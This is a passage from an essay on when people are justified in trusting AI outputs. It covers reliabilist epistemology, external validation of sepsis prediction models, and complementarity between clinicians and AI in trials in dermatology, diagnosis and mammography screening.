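The generality problem is that any judgment is an instance of many processes, which differ in how reliable they are. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) takes up this problem for people who simply believe an AI system's outputs. He notes that image classifiers fail on most possible inputs. In one experiment he cites, a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. If reliability meant success over all possible inputs, hardly any classifier would be reliable. Buijsman thinks this standard would be too strict, since some classifiers do very well on the inputs people actually give them.

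Buijsman rejects one way out, which is to treat "believing the classifier about upright buses" as a separate, reliable process. On most theories, whether two judgments come from the same process depends on what happens in the believer's mind, and someone who just reads a label does the same thing whether or not the bus is upright. A theory that instead separated processes by every factor that affects accuracy would go too far. Someone who adds two numbers when she should multiply them gets 3 × 5 wrong and 2 × 2 right, so on this theory she would eventually count as having a perfectly reliable process for multiplying 2 by 2.

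Buijsman's solution is to define the process broadly but measure its reliability over a limited range of cases. If the output is "hammer", the range includes pictures that the classifier labels "hammer" and pictures of hammers that it labels something else. All of these inputs must differ from the actual one only in small and plausible ways. Success over this range must also not be an accident. Training on similar cases can meet this last condition, although he leaves a full account of the condition to future work.

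The solution works well for the subgroups he discusses. Programs that guessed gender from photographs of faces were right about 99% of the time for white men, but only 65.3% of the time for the group with the worst results. On his view, a user with a white man's photograph should rely on the 99% figure, and a user with an African-American woman's photograph should look at results for faces like hers. An average over everyone would be too low for the first user and too high for the second.

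Buijsman's condition on outputs is less useful to a patient. For a "benign" verdict at the first clinic, it counts the 860 moles that the team called benign and the 95 harmless ones that it called malignant. The team was right about 855 of these 955, or 90%. But a patient who has heard "benign" knows that his mole is not among the 95, so the relevant figure for him is still 99.4% (855 of 860). Buijsman includes the missed instances because he wants to know whether a process can recognise a certain kind of thing, whereas the patient only needs to know how often this verdict is wrong.

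People also have to decide which inputs are similar. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes a practical version of the idea, in which software checks whether a new input has enough support among similar training cases and marks the regions where the answer should be "I don't know". That could protect a patient with an unusual mole, provided the measure of similarity is based on medically relevant features, since two photographs can be nearly identical pixel by pixel and show different diseases.

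Narrowing the range to people like the patient also leaves fewer cases, so the estimated miss rate is more relevant to him but less precise. If 100 of the first clinic's 1,000 moles were on dark skin and 5 of those were malignant, the team could have found all 5 and still have a true miss rate of up to 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases.)

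### A record from another hospital

A manager who buys a program usually has only its record at other hospitals to judge it by. Researchers use external validation to find out whether a program performs as well elsewhere, testing it on patients from a place that was not involved in its development.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

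Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes and had an AUC of 0.63. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and the patient had sepsis in only 12% of those. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It identified just 183 of the patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, the group an early warning might have helped most.

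These figures also show that a high success rate can mean little. When the model gave no alert, the patient did not have sepsis about 95% of the time. But 93% of all stays involved no sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowered the probability that a patient had sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis had little clinical value. A manager who wanted warnings before her doctors suspected sepsis was therefore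 relying on the model's record at a different task.

Later tests of the same version confirmed the problem. Kamran and colleagues found in 2024 that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before treatment began. In a 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues of nine hospitals in one network, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Sampling error can't explain this spread, since each hospital contributed more than 30,000 cases and none of the confidence intervals was more than about 0.03 wide. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A very large sample from one hospital can therefore show precisely how well a model works there and still be a poor guide to how well it works at another.

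Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version did better than the first at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch that share was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a manager who copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

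Part of the remaining variation came from how hospitals work. The new model gives no dependable score in the first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition before a dependable score was available, and the analysis left them out, so the good AUC there applies only to the other 70%.

The choice of past cases matters just as much within a single health system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States. The AUC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. But 68% of these were visits by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to rank below patients with a serious infection. Among patients admitted from the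 emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. The lower figure is the relevant one for a manager who wants to use the model on her wards. The overall AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers applied.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference without changing the hospitals or the definition. They examined 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system in Boston, using the second version without local retraining. When they represented each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked the scores hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.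 The hour-by-hour evaluation matches the situation of a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert.

Their results by age show why the group a program serves best can't be judged by one number. By AUC, the model did better for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75), but at the alert threshold Tuttle and colleagues used, it caught only 35% of the young patients with sepsis, compared with 67% of the old ones. Young patients seldom reached a high score, even when they were about to develop sepsis. There were only 54 sepsis cases among the young, so the true share caught could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%.

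Similar problems affect models from other developers. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), researchers applied a model trained on American intensive-care records, without retraining it, to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Its AUC was 0.84 on American patients who were not in its training data and 0.67 on the Charité patients.

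The obvious remedy is for a hospital to test a program on its own patients before anyone acts on it. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both did this by hiding the model's scores from clinicians. Hiding the scores also prevents them from affecting the records used to judge the model. Doctors who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics in response, and researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues could not rule this out for the four health systems they studied, although the rate of sepsis there did not change after the new model was introduced.

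Even a local record goes out of date. Buijsman mentions programs that predicted product demand well until the COVID-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more face masks and hand gel.

### Rare but grave errors

All these measures count errors, but Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that counting them is not enough. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) sets out his argument and replies to it. A face-recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then wrongly identify an innocent person, which hardly changes its error rate. Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and thought that a single egregious one is reason to stop regarding a program as reliable, however rare they are.

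Durán's main historical example is the Ariane 5 rocket, lost about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a 64-bit number in a space meant for 16 bits. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The example is weaker than it looks, because Ariane 5 flew differently from Ariane 4, so much of the software's good record came from flights unlike this one. Someone who asked which past flights were similar would have had doubts before the launch.

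An error can be serious because of the harm it does or because of what it reveals about the program. A loss function can account for the harm, since people can make the penalty for a missed melanoma as large as they like. But if the program labelled a photograph of a shirt button "malignant, 99%", nobody would come to harm, yet the dermatologist would have reason to wonder whether it had learned to recognise moles at all. Humphreys's argument is more convincing for errors like this, which suggest that the program may fail in other ways that the record has not yet shown. A record is a poor way to find rare failures, because a program that makes a grave error once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without one.

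Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. He calls a random error, such as a one-off fault in a calculation, epistemic bad luck, and people may still regard the program as reliable after one. To find out whether an error is random, they can run the program again under similar conditions, though Durán concedes that a rocket launch cannot simply be repeated. If the same error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. Few of the mistakes that matter to patients will count as random under this test, because many classifiers give the same output every time they receive the same image.

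He traces systematic errors to faults in the reliability indicators. An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. Tests of a face-recognition program on uncovered faces show little about how well it recognises people in surgical masks, so users should suspend judgment until people remove their masks or engineers adapt the program. An indicator may also be the wrong one, as when Wu and Zhang relied on a high score to show that their network could recognise criminals. People may rely on an indicator only while no better one is available that would lead them to give up their belief.

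An indicator may also be missing. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, which nobody had thought to check for. Durán's remedy is debate among experts, who can examine critical outputs, overrule earlier judgments about the program, and reject or retain it.

These proposals describe how experts should revise their opinion after an error, which is of limited help to the person it has already harmed. They also bring back the generality problem. Durán writes that NarxCare was reliable in every case but Kathryn's. If people may exclude each failure once they have discovered it, any program can have a perfect record on what remains. Buijsman requires people to choose the range of cases without regard to where the program succeeds, which would prevent this.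 "Patients with pets on their prescription record" is a reasonable group to exclude, unlike "patients like Kathryn", because someone could have identified it before the program failed.

Durán admits that his conditions probably won't cover every grave error, but he objects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory of justification can provide. He is right that rejecting every program after one terrible mistake would leave very few in use, and that the same rule would exclude most experienced doctors. A more moderate rule would treat a grave error as a reason to investigate. If the investigation finds a cause, people know which cases to worry about. If it doesn't, the program's good record counts for less than before, because nobody can tell which other patients are at risk.

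### Right for the wrong reasons

It would be better to discover that a program relies on the wrong things before it makes a grave error. Durán recalls a well-known classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Such a program can score well as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a measure of this fault called the justification deficit, the degree to which a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. Suppose doctors tend to lay a ruler beside a mole when they find it suspicious. A program trained on their photographs may learn to classify a mole as malignant whenever it detects a ruler. Its accuracy could be high, but its justification deficit would be high too, because the ruler has no bearing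 on whether the mole is cancerous. At a clinic where nurses measure every mole, the program would classify benign moles as malignant.

The researchers tested the measure on two benchmarks and found that high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit. They concluded that standard training routinely sacrifices justification for better predictions. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) has a similar aim for biomedical models. Its test, based on proof by contradiction, is meant to show whether a model relies on true clinical cues or on spurious correlations.

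The main limit of the justification deficit is that someone has to know which features are causally irrelevant. Both benchmarks had a known causal structure, whereas in medicine the causes are often part of what researchers are trying to discover. A ruler is clearly irrelevant, but a slight difference in colour could come from the camera or from the disease. The researchers present the measure as covering one tractable part of justification, and as a way to evaluate models rather than train them. A program with a low deficit can also be inaccurate, because it could use only the mole and still classify it wrongly.

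A high deficit does not show that a particular verdict is wrong. In the clinic that supplied the photographs, the ruler may be an excellent sign of cancer, because experienced dermatologists decide when to use it. A reliabilist could say that the program's verdicts there are justified as long as the dermatologists keep that habit. But those verdicts mostly reflect the dermatologists' own suspicions, so a patient would be mistaken to treat the program's agreement with his doctor as a second opinion.

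## Testing the human and the AI together

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a model's accuracy doesn't establish that clinicians reason more accurately when they use it. In a trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through descriptions of difficult cases. All of them could use ordinary reference works, and about half could also use the language model GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. A patient who had heard only about the 92% would have expected far too much from a doctor with access to the model.

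The patient with the mole therefore needs the record of the dermatologist and her program working together, under the protocol the clinic actually uses. That record is harder to keep than a record of the program's accuracy, which requires only the program's outputs and the pathologists' findings. Ferrario and colleagues note that to find out what the dermatologist and the program add to each other, the clinic must also record her own judgment, the final verdict and how she got from one to the other. If she always sees the program's output first, she has no unaided judgment to record, and the clinic would have to test her separately on moles she judges without the program.

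### Measuring what the pair adds

Complementarity is the result in which a human-AI team makes smaller errors than either the human or the AI alone. Let L_H, L_AI and L_HAI be the average losses of the human, the AI and the team on a set of past cases D. The team achieves complementarity on D if

L_HAI(D) < min{L_H(D), L_AI(D)}.

Suppose a clinic has followed up 1,000 moles and counts every mistake equally. The clinician alone errs in 12% of them, the AI alone in 10% and the team in 8%. The team has achieved complementarity because it errs less often than either the clinician or the AI alone.

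The team can outperform both the clinician and the program only if the two make different mistakes. Say that both are wrong about 40 moles, only the clinician is wrong about another 80, and only the program is wrong about another 60. If the clinician keeps every verdict on which they agree, the 40 shared mistakes remain. On the 140 moles where they disagree, always following the program would add 60 mistakes, and always following her own opinion would add 80. The team made 80 mistakes in all, so she chose wrongly in 40 of these disagreements and correctly in 100. Complementarity requires her to choose correctly in more than 80 of the 140, or 57%. She therefore needs some ability to tell whether she or the program is wrong, which is a different skill from judging moles.

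The *gross gain* is the better single loss minus the team's loss:

Δ(D) = min{L_H(D), L_AI(D)} − L_HAI(D).

Here it is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, or 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 moles than the program would have made alone. The *net gain* subtracts the cost of working together, c(D), multiplied by a rate λ that converts cost into loss:

Δ_net(D) = Δ(D) − λc(D).

If the team needed 50 extra staff hours and the clinic sets λ at 0.0003 per hour, the net gain is 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005. At 0.0005 per hour, it is 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005, and the clinic would judge the collaboration not worth the extra time. The team spent two and a half hours for each mistake it avoided. Setting λ at 0.0003 means the clinic would spend up to three hours and twenty minutes to avoid a mistake, while at 0.0005 it would spend at most two hours.

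The formula needs care because the losses in this example are averages, while the cost is a total. If the clinic followed up 2,000 moles in 100 hours with the same error rates, the gross gain would still be 0.02. But at the lower rate, the cost term would double to 0.03 and the net gain would become negative. A manager can avoid this by using the cost per mole, which is three minutes in both cases, and setting the rate to match.

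Ferrario and colleagues suggest that an institution could take the rate from its own policies, from thresholds health economists already use, or from consultation with experts and the people affected. The choice matters because the clinic pays for the hours while the patient suffers from the mistakes, so the patient would probably choose a lower rate than the manager.

A small gain may also be due to chance. If the clinic had tested the program on one set of 1,000 moles and the team on another, the 95% confidence interval for the gross gain would run from about −0.005 to 0.045, which includes zero. Testing both on the same moles gives a more precise estimate of the gain.

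### Reliable teams without a gain

A team can be reliable without complementarity. If a program never errs, a clinician who simply follows it gives reliable verdicts, even though the team can't do better than the program alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat this as a degenerate case, but the same holds in ordinary cases. If the program errs in 1% of cases and the team in 1.2%, because the clinician sometimes overrules the program wrongly, the patient still has good grounds for accepting the team's verdict, though he might reasonably ask why anyone overrules the program.

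Complementarity is not sufficient either. If the clinician errs in 45% of cases, the program in 40% and the team in 35%, the team has a larger gross gain than the team in the first example, but it is still wrong more than a third of the time. An overall gain can also hide a loss for some group of patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence about a team's technical performance and advise regulators not to require it by law.

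They say it supports the claim that either partner alone would have been less reliable. That claim helps a manager decide whether to keep the dermatologist, the program or both. It is less useful to the patient, who can't choose among the three. To decide whether to go home, he needs to know how often the team's "benign" verdicts are wrong.

Even an unreliable program can be part of a reliable team. Suppose a dermatologist errs on 100 of 1,000 moles and her program errs on 300, and that their mistakes are independent. She keeps her own verdict when the program agrees with her and asks a colleague to decide when it doesn't. The program will disagree with her about 70 of the moles she got wrong and 270 of those she got right, so the colleague sees 340. If he is right nine times out of ten, he leaves 7 of her mistakes uncorrected and wrongly overturns 27 of her correct verdicts. He never sees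 the 30 moles that she and the program both got wrong, so the team makes 64 mistakes in total. If she had sent him 340 moles chosen at random, the total would have stayed at about 100, so the program's disagreement helped even though its verdicts were poor.

The calculation is optimistic for two reasons: people and programs often misjudge the same difficult moles, and the colleague may do worse on those too. The drawback is that, by the same calculation, a third of the patients need a second opinion.

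### The dermatologist, the student and the forensic examiner

In one of their three examples, Ferrario and colleagues count complementarity in the diligent dermatologist's favour if the gain is more than trivial and achieving it does not overburden her. They expect the burden to shrink as she gains experience. But everything in this example is favourable. Her training, the manufacturer's studies and the clinic's audits would give a patient good grounds for accepting her verdicts even if she and the program together performed only as well as the program alone, so it is hard to see how much the complementarity contributes.

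Jack, the mathematics student with the unreliable chatbot, is a better test, because there is hardly any other evidence in his favour. He catches the chatbot's mistakes, and its solutions sometimes help him catch his own. Ferrario and colleagues think Lloyd has some reason to accept the pair's answers, even though they rate its reliability as low. This fits their view that reliability comes in degrees, but fits less well with a definition that makes Lloyd justified if and only if the process is reliable.

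It is also unclear whether the chatbot is the reason Jack does well, since he might do as well with his textbooks alone. To find out, somebody would have to compare how he does with the books and the chatbot to how he does with only the books. The same problem arises at a clinic that introduces a program and a second-opinion rule in the same month.

The third example is Clarice, a certified forensic examiner who compares recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Her laboratory has a speaker recognition tool that performs well within tested limits on conditions such as recording length and language. She and the tool usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly, but each extra round with the tool takes time and she must document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. The laboratory welcomes complementarity when it takes little extra work, but doesn't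 aim for it. Judges have reason to accept the laboratory's results mainly because of peer review, proficiency tests and rules about when not to use the tool.

This is the most useful of the three because it describes a team that is reliable but barely more accurate than its better member. Suppose the better of the two errs in 2% of cases and the team in 1.9%, at two extra hours per case. Avoiding one mistake then takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year of an examiner's work. A laboratory with a backlog may consider that too long, while an innocent defendant may consider it worthwhile. Agreement between Clarice and the tool is also weak evidence if a noisy line misleads both in the same way.

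### A hundred experiments

For several years researchers mostly asked whether AI helped people, not whether people helped the AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that allowed both comparisons. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

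Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a dermatologist does. Tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could have been due to chance.

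The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This fits the arithmetic of the 140 disputed moles, where the result depended on choosing well.

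The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and many participants were students or online workers with no expertise. The experiments also differed so much that their average poorly predicts the result in any particular clinic. Still, newer systems have not reversed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating analysis from the same research group, puts the gain over people alone at 0.53, based on 1,955 results, and the loss against the better of the two working alone at 0.35. The second comparison could use only 171 results because most experiments had not tested the AI by itself.

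A patient can infer from this that his doctor will probably do better with a good program than without one, but not that the two together will do better than the program alone.

### Clinicians with AI since 2025

Recent trials with clinicians mostly point the same way, and some of them show where the loss occurs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that set out its own analysis, compared it with the physician's and listed the disagreements. Some physicians saw the program's analysis first, while others first wrote down their own. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on written cases, and showed some of them suggestions from GPT-5. In *A multimodal vision foundation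 model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians classified images of skin lesions with and without a program called PanDerm. The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within each row:

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, GPT-4 (Goh) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Difficult cases, GPT-4 with a set workflow | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
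| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Skin lesions, PanDerm | 69% | 80% | 81% |

None of the four teams achieved complementarity, though the AI's lead over the team in the second and fourth rows could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues report the AI's score alone as both 87% and 90%, and it is based on only 30 responses. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that in studies with all three groups, clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

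In the kidney trial, doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 suggested the right one. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a mistaken suggestion, but few of those doctors can have seen a mistaken suggestion, because the model was usually right. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that doctors' ability to recognise a correct suggestion may limit the results more than the model's accuracy does. A meeting report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes the same problem among 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

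Other clinicians give bad advice too much weight. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so everyday accuracy would suffer much less. If 3% of suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy would fall by about one percentage point, and a slight improvement on the other 97% would make up for it. A woman whose mammogram was among the 3% would still have been better off with an unaided radiologist.

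Physicians who saw the program's analysis first did about as well overall as those who wrote down their own opinion first, and they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. So patients shouldn't assume that a doctor is safer if she forms her opinion before seeing the program's analysis, at least when the program is better than she is. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the physician's first answers influenced the program's analysis, although it was instructed to work independently. When that happens, the program's agreement adds little as a second opinion.

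All these trials used written cases or selected images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to a real visit by having physicians conduct simulated consultations with and without an AI that offered diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 65% of consultations without the AI and 75% with it. This supports a modest expectation of benefit from such a tool, although physicians using it still left the correct diagnosis out of their top three in a quarter of consultations.

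### What the patient with the mole can learn

There are many studies of AI in skin cancer, but few test clinicians and AI together on real patients. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* gathers earlier reviews in which AI raised the share of cancers caught by generalists from 64.6% to 92.5%, and by expert dermatologists from 84.2% to 86.3%. The generalists also raised more false alarms. How much patients benefit therefore depends greatly on which clinician they see, and a figure for "clinicians" in general may mislead them. All of these studies were experiments using curated images.

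In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) found 11 eligible studies that assessed patients as they came in. Nine reported results for dermatologists, five for AI alone and only one for dermatologists using AI.

That study, by Winkler and colleagues in 2023, involved 22 dermatologists, 38 melanomas and 190 other lesions. The AI alone missed 7 melanomas and raised 21 false alarms. With its help, the dermatologists missed at most 3 melanomas and raised 31 false alarms. (The review gives a sensitivity of 91.9%, which means 3 misses, but its figure for overall accuracy fits only if they missed none.) If all mistakes count equally, the AI's total is 28 and the team's is between 31 and 34, so the team did not achieve complementarity. If a missed cancer counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the AI's total is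 161 and the team's is between 31 and 91, so the team is clearly better. The dermatologists alone, with about 6 misses and 53 false alarms, did worst under both weightings.

Whether this team achieved complementarity therefore depends on the penalties, and most patients would surely prefer the second set. But 38 melanomas are too few to establish a miss rate. Even if the team caught all 38, its true miss rate could be as high as 8%. The study also included only patients with lesions that already looked suspicious or pigmented. The patient can take the study as encouraging evidence about teams like his, but he still needs his own clinic's record.

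### The Swedish screening trial

The evidence from breast cancer screening is much stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading, in which an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

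Screening should be judged by the cancers it misses as well as those it finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for interval cancers, which are detected between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the comparison group (about 93 women), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

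Before the trial, the researchers decided they needed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and an upper limit of 1.18 narrowly does so. The new procedure is therefore not much worse than the old one in this respect. The trial doesn't establish that it is better, even though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced a 12% reduction.

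Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity with AI came mainly from the additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed anyone. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

No group in MASAI had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show complementarity. But it gives a woman invited to screening better evidence than any of the trials that could show it. MASAI compared the whole procedure with the one she would otherwise get, and it followed ordinary women long enough to count many of the cancers that screening missed. She can infer that fewer than 2 in 1,000 women had an interval cancer, and that having one radiologist instead of two read most examinations did not noticeably increase that number.

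*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a British evaluation of Google's mammography AI. The AI found 54% of cancers in past mammograms, and the first human reader found 44%. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, detection rose by 17.7%. A simulation can't show how radiologists would behave once they knew that the other reader was a program. And when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its threshold. These results are a good reason to run a trial, but they give a patient much less evidence than MASAI does.

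Even MASAI's results come from one protocol and one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under the Swedish protocol, the score decides how many radiologists look at a mammogram, so an update also changes what the radiologists do. The trial did not test this change, though sending more cancers to two readers seems like an improvement.

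The people in a team can also change. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The share of their unaided colonoscopies in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before they started using AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Other things may have changed in that time, so the AI may not be the cause. If it is, a clinic that measures its doctors' unaided performance only after they have got used to the AI will overestimate how much the AI helps them.

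## How sure a third party must be, and when to stop accepting

No matter how well a clinic tests its dermatologists and their program together, some of their "benign" verdicts will be wrong. A verdict can be more or less reliable, but the patient must either have a biopsy or go home, so he needs a threshold, a level of risk above which he will have the biopsy.

### How small a risk is small enough

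Let p be the chance that the mole is malignant. Let B be the benefit of a biopsy to someone with cancer, after subtracting the scar and the bill, and let C be its cost to someone without cancer. The expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so the biopsy is worth having if

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

At the first clinic, where 5% of moles are malignant, 5 of the 860 patients who heard "benign" had cancer, a risk of 0.58%. A patient who sets B at 99 and C at 1 has a threshold of 1%, so he can accept the verdict and skip the biopsy. If he sets B at 199, his threshold is 0.5% and he should have the biopsy. In this group, 171 patients have a harmless mole for every one with cancer, so a biopsy makes sense only for someone who thinks finding a cancer outweighs more than 171 needless biopsies.

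A verdict changes what a patient should do only if it moves his risk across his threshold. The patient with the 0.5% threshold gains little from the verdict, because his risk is above that level both before and after it. At the walk-in clinic, where only 1% of moles are malignant, a "benign" verdict would leave him with a risk of 0.11%, and he could go home.

He may also have a third option, such as coming back in three months for another photograph. If that would catch most cancers in time, the benefit of having the biopsy today instead of waiting might be 49 rather than 199. This raises the threshold to 2%, and he could reasonably wait.

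The manager also has to consider other patients. If her clinic biopsied everyone who was told "benign", it would do 860 more biopsies to find five cancers, and patients with a known melanoma might wait longer for surgery. Suppose she values this patient's health exactly as he does, with B at 199 and C at 1, but counts the delay to others as an extra half unit of harm from every biopsy. C is then 1.5, B is 198.5 and the threshold is 0.75%. She would send him home, although he would choose the biopsy.

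A regulator can demand stronger evidence than a patient can. The 0.58% comes from only five missed cancers in 860 "benign" verdicts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.4%. A patient who must choose today can only use the best estimate. A regulator's mistake would affect every clinic in the market, so officials may want the whole interval to lie below 1%. At the same error rate, that would take about 2,500 "benign" verdicts. However, patients who would have benefited from the program must wait while the manufacturer collects the extra verdicts.

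Ferrario and colleagues allow for similar differences in λ, the rate that converts the burden of working together into prediction errors. They say institutions may legitimately choose different rates for the same task, depending on the stakes, the workload and the supply of staff, but should report and justify their choice. They expect high-risk institutions such as hospitals to have higher rates, which a shortage of staff would explain. But a higher rate means spending less time to avoid each mistake, and hospitals have a reason to spend more because their mistakes are serious.

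The label "benign" also depends on a threshold score, below which the program uses it, that the manufacturer or the clinic chose. A patient with a stricter threshold would do better to ask what the risk is.

### Whether stakes change justification

In this calculation, the stakes affect only what the patient should do. Schmidt and Blatt make the stronger claim that the stakes also affect whether his belief is justified. They object that computational reliabilism doesn't settle how often a process must be right to count as reliable. It must at least be right more often than wrong, but in many uses people expect far more. They argue that the required rate rises with the moral stakes. This is a form of pragmatic encroachment, the idea that practical matters can affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it.

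The usual illustration is a pair of cases about a bank. On a Friday, a man plans to deposit a cheque, but he sees a long queue and drives home because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, and he is right. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, it seems natural to say he knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, many people would say he doesn't know until he has checked the opening hours, although he remembers them equally well in both cases.

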